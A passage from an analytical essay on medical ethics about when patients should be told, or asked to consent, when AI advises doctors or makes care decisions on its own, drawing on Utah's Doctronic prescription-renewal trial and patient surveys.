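Pruski defends silence about AI only in some cases, and he says doctors must answer truthfully if a patient asks. He accepts that a patient may object to AI for personal reasons, such as wanting to protect human jobs, and that doctors must respect a refusal even if most people would find the reason odd. Since many patients would not think to ask, he says that for now it may be prudent to tell them when AI contributes substantially to their diagnosis or treatment. He expects this to become unnecessary as AI becomes common.

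Too many notices can also leave patients worse informed. Cohen warns that "overdisclosure" makes it hard to distinguish serious risks from trivial ones. A hospital could satisfy a disclosure rule by adding a line to its forms saying that doctors consult many sources, "including supervised and unsupervised machine learning", even if no one understood the line. Cohen also considers asking patients first whether they want to know how the doctor reached her recommendation. He is sceptical, because people cannot easily judge whether they want information before they know what it is.

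Not all patients want to know when AI advises their doctor. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared his doctor to a plumber whose tools he would not ask about, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* suggests a reasonable compromise, in which background software needs no separate consent form but doctors tell patients when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis or the choice of treatment.

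### Shifting responsibility for safety

Telling patients about AI could even make them less safe. Hatherley fears that doctors, hospitals and developers will use disclosure as a "buffer" against accountability. A hospital that installs a poorly tested system could defend using it by saying that it had told every patient.

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, explain why consent is open to this misuse. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Cutting someone open is an assault unless the person has agreed to surgery. A signature does not excuse weak evidence, even if it seems to. Patients cannot inspect training data or run a trial, and often they cannot refuse, because the clinic will not treat them unless they sign its forms.

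Spector-Bagdady and London therefore want hospitals to establish that an AI tool is safe, effective and fair before anyone considers consent. Only after that, they argue, should hospitals separate tools that give patients a real choice from tools that are part of how the hospital runs. A patient can choose whether to answer a chatbot's questions about depression before a therapy appointment. But usually neither she nor her doctor can opt out of software that checks every patient's record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

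This counts against Cohen's proposal that doctors should disclose AI when they lack good grounds for believing its output. If the surgeon has reason to think the system is faulty, she should stop using it, not ask the patient to accept it. But doctors are often uncertain about an AI system without having reason to think it faulty. Cohen compares AI tested on a different population to a cancer drug that has worked only against another type of tumour. A dying patient may reasonably agree to try the drug if the doctor is honest about the evidence. Patients could likewise reasonably consent to AI when the evidence is incomplete and the alternatives are poor.

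The risk that hospitals will use disclosure to avoid blame is also a weak reason for keeping patients uninformed. A patient who consents to an operation does not give the surgeon permission to perform it carelessly. Lawmakers could likewise provide that notifying patients about AI never reduces a hospital's or developer's duty of care. Hatherley gives no example of a hospital that has avoided blame by disclosing AI, so it is unknown how often this would happen. Not telling patients can also protect a hospital, because patients who do not know that AI was involved are less likely to ask whether it caused their injury.

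### Ask, tell or do neither

In 2025, Michelle Mello, Char and Xu proposed a framework in the medical journal *JAMA* for deciding which human-overseen AI tools patients should be told about. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, by Mello, summarises the choice as "Ask, tell, or neither?", meaning that a hospital can seek consent, notify patients or do neither. The choice depends on two questions.

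The first is the risk of physical harm, which depends on the dangers of the tool, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how severe the harm could be. Patients may not need to be told about a risky tool if clinicians reliably catch its mistakes, though the evidence on how well they do so is discouraging.

The second is whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on what she is told, for example by opting out or changing her behaviour to protect her interests. If she doesn't, a notice may only worry her.

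Mello recommends that each hospital set a policy for each tool. When the hospital does tell patients, she wants it to cover six points:

1. that it is using an AI tool
2. what the tool does
3. roughly how it works, including the clinician's role
4. why the hospital believes that it improves care
5. how the hospital monitors its performance, including for different groups of patients
6. any choice the patient has about it.

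According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and her colleagues warn that telling patients about every AI tool would be impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust. They want organisations to be open about their use of AI and to involve patients in governing it, even where doctors need not mention a tool during an appointment.

The question about agency has a weakness, because the hospital partly controls the answer. If a hospital offers no way to opt out, patients can do less with the information, so the hospital has less reason to tell them. A hospital should therefore consider what choice it could reasonably offer as well as what it offers now. Organisation-level openness also helps, since patients who learn that they have no choice can press for one.

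**A sepsis alert.** Mello describes an imaginary tool called VitalSign, which scans 60 factors in a hospital patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if it predicts at least a 25% risk of sepsis. It sends no alert for Mr Park, whose health problems and recent surgery gave him unusual vital signs, and he dies. Mello uses the case to discuss liability, but it also shows how the answers to the two questions can conflict. The risk is high because a missed alert can kill, but Mr Park could have done little if he had been told about the tool. Opting out would have returned him to a less accurate check once per shift. The hospital could have asked him and his family to call a nurse if he felt worse, but it should give that advice with or without AI.

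So the hospital does not need to tell each patient about VitalSign or ask their permission to use it. Although the tool is dangerous, a notice would not have saved Mr Park. The hospital could list the tool publicly, but its main duty is to test how well the tool works for patients like him and to warn nurses not to take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well.

A patient writes to ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. AI drafts a reply, which her doctor edits and sends under the doctor's name. Most such messages carry little risk, but a careless answer to this one could harm the patient's kidneys, particularly if the doctor approved it without reading it closely. A patient who knows that AI drafted the reply can, for example, check with a pharmacist or ask the doctor to call. A short line saying that AI drafted the message and the doctor reviewed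 it would be enough, as long as the doctor did review it.

The line may make patients slightly less happy. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025) reports that people in a Duke University study mildly preferred messages written by AI but were more satisfied when told that a human had written them. HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell* reports that the researchers did not think this justified hiding AI's role, partly because doctors already have more power than their patients. The researchers are right, since a message that pleases patients only because they are mistaken about who wrote it takes advantage of their trust.

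**An AI-ranked list of treatments.** The woman with advanced cancer from the earlier example would probably live longer on treatment A but feel better on treatment B. Her doctor consults an AI system that ranks A first. A poor choice could shorten her life by months or make her remaining months miserable, and her doctor may not notice if the ranking is wrong for her. If she is told about the AI's ranking, she can say what matters to her, ask for a ranking based on quality of life or get a second opinion.

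Her doctor should therefore tell her about the AI before she chooses. Another group of researchers would go further, and one of them, Rose, told the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck that they recommend a formal consent process if a tool would significantly change the treatment plan. A separate consent form seems unnecessary here, because the woman can still choose either treatment and will have to consent to whichever she picks. She has more need to know the goal of the ranking, which Mello's six points do not explicitly mention. The doctor might say, "The software puts A first because people live longer on it, but it doesn't take into account how you feel about the side effects."

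Cohen's surgeon is in much the same position as this doctor. American law probably lets her keep quiet about the AI, but her patient could lose his prostate because of its advice. If he knew about it, he could still choose monitoring instead. She should tell him that the software favoured surgery, what it was designed to achieve, and whether she would have recommended the operation without it.

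## Whether to tell patients before AI treats them on its own

Shaw and colleagues see no general duty to tell patients about AI that supports a doctor's decision. But if the AI makes the decision, they think the patient must know about it and be able to refuse. Hatherley's objections to disclosure are also much weaker in that case, because they depend on the doctor being able to discuss the options with the patient. When AI renews a prescription by itself, no doctor is there to have that discussion.

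### Why the missing clinician matters

A patient who receives a prescription normally assumes that a clinician decided on it. Shaw and colleagues argue that patients' implicit agreement to ordinary care does not cover a process they would not expect. In Utah, a renewed prescription carries the name of a Doctronic physician, according to Drug Topics (2026), so anyone reading the label would think a doctor had approved it. That belief is correct while doctors approve every renewal, but will become false if the trial moves on to later phases.

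The assumption is weaker in some settings. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) advertises "the #1 AI doctor", so its customers know that software is involved, though they may still think a doctor signs off. A patient whose usual clinic starts sending renewals to an AI system has no such sign that software is involved.

The patient may also be the only person left who could notice an error. Crew and colleagues write that when a screening system wrongly clears someone with diabetic eye disease, treatment can start too late to prevent or slow blindness. If that patient knows that software alone cleared her, and that it looked for only one disease, she has a reason to get any blurred vision checked. The same knowledge would give the man with the blood-pressure tablets a reason to ask about his kidney test. Hearing only that "AI was used" would help neither of them much,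 because they need to know what it did not check.

Timing matters because a patient cannot choose who makes a decision once it has been made. A message sent after the renewal could still prompt the man to ring the surgery before he takes the tablets, but one sent after a machine has sedated him would come too late for him to choose.

A notice can correct a false assumption or put a patient on guard, but it does not by itself let him choose who decides.

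### Consent, notice or neither

In 2024 the medical ethicists Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro published a framework in the journal *Chest* that divides AI tools into those that need formal consent, those that need only a notice and those that need neither. They told Kusterbeck that a tool's category depends on how independently it acts, whether it would change the care plan, how much clinical risk it brings, and how much work the consent process would create. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* lists five criteria, including how far the tool departs from standard practice and how much it interacts with the patient. Independence seems to matter most. Rose says patients should be part of a consent process before a tool makes decisions separately from people.

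These criteria can conflict. Rose also says that a patient may not need a notice if nothing in his care is changing. A renewal keeps the drug and dose the same, but that may be a mistake if the patient's kidneys are failing. So when no clinician decided to renew the drug, the lack of change is a poor reason not to tell the patient.

The administrative burden of telling patients is also a weaker objection when care is autonomous, because an app can show a notice to a thousand patients without taking any clinician's time. Rose worries that long consent conversations take up clinicians' time and can confuse or frighten patients, which is a good reason to keep the conversations short.

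Shaw and colleagues sort example tools into those that need explicit consent and those that need only implicit consent. A monitor that measures how deeply a patient is anaesthetised needs only implicit consent, because the anaesthetist interprets the reading. An experimental system that sets the dose from such readings needs explicit consent, and so does Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson sedation machine, because it also determines the dose.

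Two of their other examples need explicit consent even though the AI does not choose a treatment. In one, an AI predicts from a normal-looking heart tracing that a patient will develop atrial fibrillation. A doctor who acts on the prediction may prescribe lifelong blood thinners, which increase the risk of bleeding, without ever seeing a tracing that shows the disease. She makes the decision but cannot check the prediction behind it. By the same reasoning, a patient might deserve to know that the doctor approving his renewal cannot see his laboratory results.

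The other example is a chatbot that takes a patient's history in place of a person. Shaw and colleagues want consent here so that the patient knows he is not talking to a doctor, but a notice alone would tell him that. They exclude software that follows a simple "if A, then do B" rule.

The table applies both approaches to tools discussed earlier.

| Tool | Rose and Shapiro | Shaw and colleagues |
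|---|---|---|
| Doctronic renewal that a doctor approves first | Probably notice | Explicit consent to the AI interview |
| Doctronic renewal with later review or a sample audit | Consent | Explicit consent |
| Autonomous eye screening (IDx-DR) | Consent | Explicit consent |
| Insulin app that applies a clinician's dosing rule (UpDoc) | Unclear, because the app acts alone but within her plan | Probably no specific consent |
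| AI ranking that leads a doctor to change the treatment | Consent | Usually implicit consent |

They mostly disagree about tools that advise a doctor. Where AI prescribes or diagnoses alone, both would ask the patient first.

### Tuberculosis screening without a radiologist

Asking patients before AI treats them on its own is easiest when they could see a clinician instead. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses autonomous diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients often don't have that option.

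One of their cases is CAD4TB, software used in Tanzania to read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Its main attraction is that it can work without a radiologist or an internet connection. In an early validation study there, its area under the curve was 0.84, meaning that if researchers picked one person with confirmed tuberculosis and one without it at random, the software would score the person with the disease higher 84% of the time. People it flags go for further tests, but someone it wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect others. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients do not learn that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask a person to check.

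In Zambia, researchers found that AI could match radiologists at reading chest X-rays and performed acceptably in screening for diabetic eye disease. Brown and Yamoah object that this work established accuracy but didn't address whether patients knew about the AI or could question its results. They also describe chatbots in Ghana, offered by mobile phone companies and digital health platforms, that assess symptoms and advise people whether to seek care. These chatbots may be some users' first contact with the health system.

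Evidence about what patients know is limited. Brown and Yamoah surveyed no patients and relied largely on what validation studies and national AI strategies leave out. Nurses may have told patients about the AI even when a study does not mention consent. Brown and Yamoah present their proposals as hypotheses for others to test.

They propose telling patients, in plain words and in their own language, that a computer analysed their data and that they can ask for a person to review the result. A sentence from a health worker would be better than a long form. Patients should also get an explanation they can understand, and every system should let them or their clinician get that review before anyone acts on the result.

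Many clinics use the software because they have no radiologist, so human review is the hardest of these to provide. A clinic could send a disputed X-ray to a radiologist elsewhere, but without an internet connection this might take days. Brown and Yamoah would make human review a condition of using the software. Applied strictly, this condition could leave some clinics with no screening. These clinics would do better to tell patients about the software immediately and offer whatever check they can, such as a laboratory test for anyone who keeps coughing after a clear result.

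### Objections to advance notice

Telling patients about AI could lead some of them to decline safer care. Suppose a clinic offers autonomous eye screening to 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs attention, and telling them about the AI leads one in ten to decline. The AI would have detected about 9 of the 10 people with retinopathy who declined. If the clinic refers them to an eye doctor instead and 22% go, as in the trial by Wolf and colleagues, even a doctor who never misses a case would find only about 2. Six or seven people would then miss a timely diagnosis because they were told about the AI.

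The clinic can tell patients about the AI and still prevent much of this harm. Shaw and colleagues say that a patient asked for consent should hear the risks and benefits of going without AI as well as those of using it. Stein and colleagues propose three levels of communication based on risk, and they consider the danger of the non-AI alternative when deciding whether a system is intermediate or high risk. The clinic could also photograph the eyes of patients who decline AI and send the pictures to a human grader, so that these patients don't need another appointment.

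Some patients will still decline and do worse. Consent law already allows this when a patient refuses an operation that would help her. Concern for safety can also require more disclosure. Shaw and colleagues suggest that hospitals should perhaps tell patients when they are not using AI that would improve the patients' care.

Physicians raised more practical objections in focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*. They worried that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and create paperwork. One bioinformatician, much like Pruski, asked whether surgeons should also need permission to use a particular type of suture. The comparison doesn't fit AI that treats patients on its own, because a suture plays no part in deciding whether to operate.

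In an emergency there may be no time to tell the patient. An automated defibrillator analyses an unconscious person's heart rhythm to determine whether she needs a shock, and a bystander who waited for her consent would let her die. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* discusses the work of Kenneth Iserson, a professor of emergency medicine who would apply the existing legal exceptions for emergencies to AI. This is sensible, but the exceptions don't justify failing to tell patients before AI renews their prescriptions or screens their eyes, when there is plenty of time.

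Telling patients about each decision is impractical when an AI makes decisions frequently. An insulin pump, for example, would send 288 notices a day. One conversation before the patient starts using the pump can cover all its adjustments, provided that someone talks to her again if the system changes substantially. A change in supervision also calls for a new conversation. A Doctronic patient who agreed to take part while doctors approved every renewal has not agreed to renewals without their approval, so the company should ask him again when his drug moves to phase two.

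Consent also means little if the patient has no alternative. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* notes that AI may be the only diagnostic tool available in some places. Clinics there should notify patients without pretending to offer a choice. A health worker could say, "We have no one here who can read your X-ray, so a computer will do it. It can miss tuberculosis, so come back if you are still coughing." The patient can still refuse the X-ray, but if she accepts it, she knows what to do if the result is wrong. Doctronic could not claim to have no alternative, since it told Utah that it had more than 100 physicians in the state.

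A final objection to telling patients is that autonomous care may become normal. Shaw and colleagues think that once AI is the accepted medical standard for a task, doctors can assume that patients consent to it, as they do with a CT scanner. Donahue, in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, likens saying that AI is here to stay to a burglar telling a householder to get used to him. He cites research showing that about 65% of US hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models and that fewer than half of those check them for bias. A practice can therefore become common before anyone knows whether it is fair, so doctors cannot assume from its being common that patients have agreed to risks nobody has measured.

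Donahue's figures concern tools that make predictions for hospitals, not AI that treats patients on its own. He is still right that common use does not prove consent. But familiarity would remove one reason to tell patients. If everyone knew that AI renewed most prescriptions, the man with the blood-pressure tablets would no longer assume that a doctor had renewed his. He would still need to know what the AI had not checked and how to reach a doctor. Shaw and colleagues also list independent decision-making as a sufficient reason for specific consent, so even on their view, wide use might not justify failing to tell patients about autonomous care.

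### Refusing autonomous care

Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons include the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their values and the bias and opacity of AI systems, as well as worries about society's future.

Both arguments are stronger against autonomous care than against AI that advises a doctor. The woman choosing between treatments A and B can still talk about what she wants with a doctor who uses AI, but if the AI chooses alone, she may have to refuse it to have that conversation. A doctor might also know that the system performs badly for patients like her, though many doctors would not. The argument from values matters less for eye screening, where the question is whether the patient has a disease.

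In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah and colleagues (2026) distinguish two requests a patient may be making when she refuses AI. She may want it kept away from her data or out of her care. They think this request deserves substantial weight, particularly when the AI makes consequential decisions. She may also want the hospital to provide staff, time and equipment for an alternative. They find this harder to justify, and they reject an unlimited duty to maintain a complete parallel service without AI.

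They wrote about language models that a clinician supervises, and think such models should not make final decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The limits they set therefore do not fully apply to autonomous care. A patient who objects to her doctor's AI assistant still gets a doctor's decision, even if she is told that the hospital cannot remove the assistant. If she objects to an autonomous system, she may get no decision at all unless someone offers an alternative, so she has a stronger claim to one.

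Providing an alternative may also cost less than Hatherley feared when he imagined hospitals keeping a second set of X-ray and ECG machines. The alternative to an AI renewal is an ordinary renewal, which clinics already offer. That could change if clinics cut the staff who handle renewals, so a clinic that adopts autonomous AI should keep enough clinicians for the patients who refuse it.

Temsah and colleagues compare AI to a trainee who takes part in an operation or a colleague who stands in for the usual surgeon. In both cases, patients have a recognised interest in knowing who contributes to their care. The stand-in comparison fits autonomous AI even better than the supervised tools they had in mind, because autonomous AI takes the clinician's place.

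They recommend that clinicians first find out what a patient objects to. Suppose the man with two days' supply of tablets refuses an AI renewal on a Friday. If he dislikes giving his data to Doctronic, a review by one of its doctors will not help, and he needs to contact his own clinic. If he wants someone to consider his kidney result, any doctor who can see the result can do that. Either way, someone should tell him how long he will have to wait. If his doctor cannot answer until Wednesday, a pharmacist may be able to give him an emergency supply, so that he does not run out of medicine because he refused AI.

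A clinic need not put a patient who refuses AI treatment ahead of others who are waiting for a doctor. But it should not make him wait longer to discourage him from refusing. Temsah and colleagues say refusal should not lead to coercion or worse care.

### What Doctronic must tell patients

Section 6.G of the agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a notice when a patient asks for a renewal, before the AI discusses the request with him. Doctronic must tell him:

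1. the company's name and contact details
2. that he is interacting with generative AI
3. exactly how the company will use and share his data, including his conversation with the AI
4. that he can complain to the state's AI office, with a phone number or website for doing so.

The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and the patient must acknowledge it before using the AI. This timing is right because the patient can still leave before the AI decides anything, although acknowledging a notice is not the same as consenting.

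Schedule B also requires patients to receive "notice of the program" and consent to take part, and the website to clearly present the option of a physician's review throughout. It does not specify what the notice must contain. A patient could therefore know he is talking to AI and still think a doctor will approve the result.

| What the patient needs to know | What the agreement requires Doctronic to tell him |
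|---|---|
| Whether a doctor reviews the renewal, and when | Nothing specific |
| How often the AI is wrong | Nothing; performance results go to the state |
| What the AI cannot see, such as laboratory results | Nothing |
| How to reach a clinician | That he can request a physician's review at any point |
| What happens if he refuses the AI | That he can request a physician, but nothing specific about cost or delay |

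Doctronic's public pages do not reliably supply this missing information. Its page about the Utah program, updated on 23 July 2026, says that a physician does not need to approve each renewal, but doctors were still approving all of them at the time. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* call the same service "physician-authorized". A patient cannot tell from either description whether a doctor will look at their request before the pharmacy receives it.

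The accuracy figures are also misleading. The program page reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's treatment plans in 99.2% of cases, and a state spokesperson gave Axios a similar figure (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Schedule B shows that the 99.2% comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, not prescription renewals. The study, which Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote, also found that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. For renewals in Utah, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations.

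About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated the risk of its AI's disagreements with doctors, and that none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring, although Doctronic was rating its own AI.

Refusing the AI may also cost money. According to Axios, patients the AI turns down can get a code for a free video consultation. Doctronic's program page offers other patients a video visit for $39 or their insurance copay, while the AI renewal is currently free. The agreement promises that patients who prefer human judgement can get it "without barriers". It is unclear whether a patient who asks for a doctor's review has to pay the $39. If so, the fee is a barrier, especially for people who use the service because they cannot afford a doctor.

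A patient cannot count on his own doctor to catch a mistake either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the physician who wrote the original prescription may not know about the renewal. A patient who later wants to know why the AI renewed his tablets may not be able to find out. Doctronic must log each decision, but the agreement exempts its AI from the usual telehealth duty to give patients their medical records.

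### A model notice

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* recommends starting with a one-sentence disclosure, followed by a short list of facts and a link to more detail, with the whole process taking 60 to 90 seconds. Its suggested sentence says that AI will assist the patient's clinician, which would be false for autonomous care. The following draft uses the same layered approach for a renewal in phase two of Utah's trial:

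> An AI system, not a doctor, will decide whether to renew your prescription. If it approves the renewal, your pharmacy can give you the medicine straight away. A doctor will check the decision within two days, but you may have taken some of the medicine by then. The doctor named on the label may not have looked at your request. The AI has a record of the medicines pharmacies have given you, but it may not have your test results or your doctor's notes. Choose a doctor if your health has changed, or if you have had a blood test and do not know the result. In the first five months of this trial, doctors agreed with 91 of every 100 renewals the AI recommended. For the other 9, they wanted more information. We do not yet know how often the AI makes mistakes that harm patients. You can choose a doctor now or at any time, at no extra cost, and you will get an answer within three working days. If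 your medicine will run out before then, ask your pharmacist about an emergency supply. Please tell your usual doctor about any renewal you get here. Choose "Let the AI decide" or "Ask a doctor to decide".

Doctronic would still have to show its contact details, its use of data and the complaints number on the same screen. The promises about time and cost are suggestions, and a company should make them only if it can keep them. For phase two, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that a clinician's review will come "soon after" the prescription. Patients need a deadline to judge how much the review protects them.

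The line about blood tests would send the man with the failing kidneys to a doctor, because he does not know his result. It would also send some people whose results are normal, so the company would need enough doctors to see them.

The second paragraph would have to change with each phase. In phase one, it should say that a doctor must approve the renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase three, it should say that doctors check only 5 to 10 of every 100 renewals, so a doctor probably won't check this one.

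*Reducing misdiagnosis* also recommends asking patients to explain the AI's role in their own words. An app could ask one question before letting the patient continue: "Will a doctor check this renewal before you get your medicine?" Anyone who answers yes in phase two should see the explanation again, and if many people answer yes, the company should rewrite it.

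## What patients want and how they respond to being told

Most patients say they want to know when AI is involved in their care. Their behavior once they know is harder to establish from surveys, because respondents don't have to read the information they ask for or wait longer for a doctor if they reject AI.

### How many patients want to know

The Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 72% thought it extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them about using AI in their care, while 7% thought it not too important or not at all important.

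Half of the sample also said whether a provider should tell them about six uses of AI. About one in ten were unsure about each use.

| What the AI does | Provider should tell me | Provider need not tell me |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Makes a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explains laboratory results | 80% | 11% |
| Takes notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Orders prescription refills from a pharmacy | 64% | 25% |
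| Schedules an appointment | 56% | 33% |

More people want to hear about AI that could affect a medical decision than about AI that books appointments, but over half want to hear about both. Fewer people might have wanted all six notices if the question had included the possibility that notices would lengthen forms or take time from the consultation.

The figure for refills does not measure what people think of Utah's trials. The task it covers, "Order prescription refills from a pharmacy", sounds like an errand, and *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) classifies it as behind-the-scenes administration. Doctronic's AI judges whether a patient should stay on a drug, which is closer to the tasks that about 80% want to know about.

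Yam and colleagues found that most respondents favoured disclosure across age, gender, education, and racial and ethnic groups. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know about AI that reads scans, makes diagnoses or explains laboratory results. Among respondents, 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, 63% wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

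### How many patients have been told

Only 16% of the Americans surveyed said that, to the best of their knowledge, a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% were not sure. The question was about use, so some of the 16% may have guessed or seen the software on a screen, although The HIPAA Journal's *Survey Reveals Patients Want to Know When and How AI is Used* presents them as patients whose doctor had told them. Of the 16%, only 22% said they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used AI.

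The Patients Association, a British charity, asked patients whether anyone had told them about the use of AI in their care. According to Digital Health News' *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), 71% of the 243 respondents thought it very important to know. About half (49%) believed AI had played a part in their care, but only 10% said someone had clearly told them, and 39% said nobody had. Since 10% and 39% add up to 49%, these are probably shares of all respondents. If so, about one in five of those who believed AI was involved had been clearly told.

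These 243 people chose to answer a charity's survey, and patients with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to do so. The results therefore cannot show what share of British patients want to know about AI, or how many have heard about it from their doctor. They do show that some patients believe AI has affected their care without anyone telling them. Respondents worried mostly about safety, with 89% wanting it to be the top priority in new regulation and 6% choosing speed of access.

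Pruski expected notices to become unnecessary as AI becomes common, but so far Americans do not seem to be growing more comfortable with it. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) describes a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024.

### What patients want to know, and whether they want to be asked

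For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Minteer and colleagues held three online focus groups with 42 US patients in late 2022. Participants typed their answers over two days, after reading about four heart-related tools: a smartwatch that reads heart rhythms, a stethoscope that classifies murmurs, a monitor for people recovering from a heart attack and a system that predicts sepsis after surgery.

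Two thirds of respondents (28 of 42) thought it important for their care team to tell them about every use of AI. In written comments, however, some said they did not need to hear about AI that schedules appointments and mainly wanted to know when AI played a critical part in a diagnosis, an operation or monitoring.

Patients wanted to know who made a tool, how well it had performed, and whether its makers had tested it on people like them. They also asked who oversaw it, whether anyone would share or sell their data, how it compared with ordinary care, and what it would cost them. Many trusted a tool more if their care team reviewed its results.

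Participants disagreed about consent. One "could not care less" and expected doctors to use AI without asking. Some would have given one broad consent, some wanted to decide only when their data went to an outside company, and others wanted to give permission every time. A hospital that told every patient about AI but asked permission only for some uses would satisfy many but not all of them.

These patients were unusually well educated, with 34 of the 42 holding at least a bachelor's degree. They answered at about the time ChatGPT first appeared, so few can have had much experience talking to AI.

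### Where clinicians and ethicists disagree

Views in the Texas focus groups in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* differed largely by profession. Patient advocates and ethicists mostly wanted doctors to tell patients about AI, especially when it contributes to a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a message to the patient. One ethicist also wanted the notice to cover the AI's possible bias and its influence on the decision.

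One physician worried that explaining AI would take up most of the time with patients. Another pointed out that doctors can't turn some models off, so a patient who objected might be unable to get care from those doctors at all. Some participants suggested telling patients without letting them opt out.

That compromise would deal with the physicians' objection to opt-outs and give patients the information most of them want, but it would not give patients more say, which 63% of Americans want. The sample was also small and lopsided, with only two patient advocates and one ethicist among the 19 participants, so the study is more useful for understanding the disagreement than for estimating how common each view is.

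*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a pilot of a British survey on what ethical guidance for clinicians should contain. Most of the 42 respondents were patients or health professionals, recruited through social media and networks of people interested in medical AI. Disagreement followed professional lines less neatly in this survey, and large majorities rated all six proposed themes important or essential, including patients' autonomy and clinicians' accountability for using AI.

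Their comments show that people who agree in this way can still hold quite different views. A clinician wrote that most patients want a professional to decide for them, after clear communication and a chance to ask questions. A respondent with a chronic illness did not want a computer making decisions, however good its predictions, because it could not consider her circumstances and values. Some respondents stressed that patients should be able to choose whether clinicians use AI in their care. Another replied that hospitals were already using it widely without consulting patients, and that most patients would not know.

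### The same advice under different labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments on how people react to AI itself. The 2,280 participants read the same four short exchanges, in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, a fear of public places or acid reflux. The researchers changed only the stated source of the answers, which was a doctor, an AI chatbot, or an AI chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had edited it.

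People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, though just as easy to understand. In the second experiment, which used a representative British sample, they were also less willing to follow it. The differences were small. A randomly chosen person from the "doctor" group would rate the advice as more reliable than a randomly chosen person from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

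Chatbot advice revised by a doctor scored no better for reliability or empathy than advice from a chatbot alone. If patients reacted to prescriptions in the same way, a company could not expect to win back their trust just by telling them that a doctor checks the AI's work.

As a measure closer to behaviour, the second experiment let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so when they thought doctors staffed it, 19% when they thought it was a chatbot and 23% when they thought it combined the two. These differences could easily be due to chance. People who rated AI's advice lower were apparently still curious about it. But saving a link required no commitment, and the participants were reading other people's questions, not seeking help for themselves.

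The Duke University experiment mentioned earlier found a similar conflict in messages between patients and doctors. People preferred messages written by AI but were less satisfied when told AI had written them. Both effects were mild. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) report a preference for AI's writing of 0.30 points on a five-point scale, among 1,455 people. Over 75% were satisfied whoever the author was.

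People may prefer AI's writing partly because doctors' replies are short. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, people were more satisfied with AI's answers than with clinicians', and the length of clinicians' answers was associated with satisfaction. A busy doctor's reply could therefore satisfy people less than AI's even if the advice were no worse. The raters had not asked the questions themselves, and a patient waiting for an answer might care more about who wrote it.

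### Choosing a doctor who uses AI

Most of the heart patients in the focus groups said they would not think less of a doctor for using AI, and some said they would think more highly of her. An experiment in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) suggests otherwise. In it, 1,276 American adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements did not mention AI, and the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

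Every mention of AI lowered the doctor's ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 if the doctor used AI for administration, and to about 3.15 for diagnosis or treatment. The differences between the three uses were not statistically significant.

Hatherley objected that nobody had shown that people avoid doctors who use algorithms. The advertisement ratings are some evidence that they might, although rating an advertisement is very different from changing doctors. The ratings don't necessarily contradict the focus groups, because several of those patients were thinking of a doctor they had known for years, while the people rating the advertisements knew almost nothing else about the doctors in them.

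Patients' trust can also depend on how the doctor uses AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In their first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the decision was about the same when AI only highlighted features of the images as when there was no AI. Trust was lower when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

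The second experiment, with 570 participants, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. The table gives average trust in her decision on a seven-point scale.

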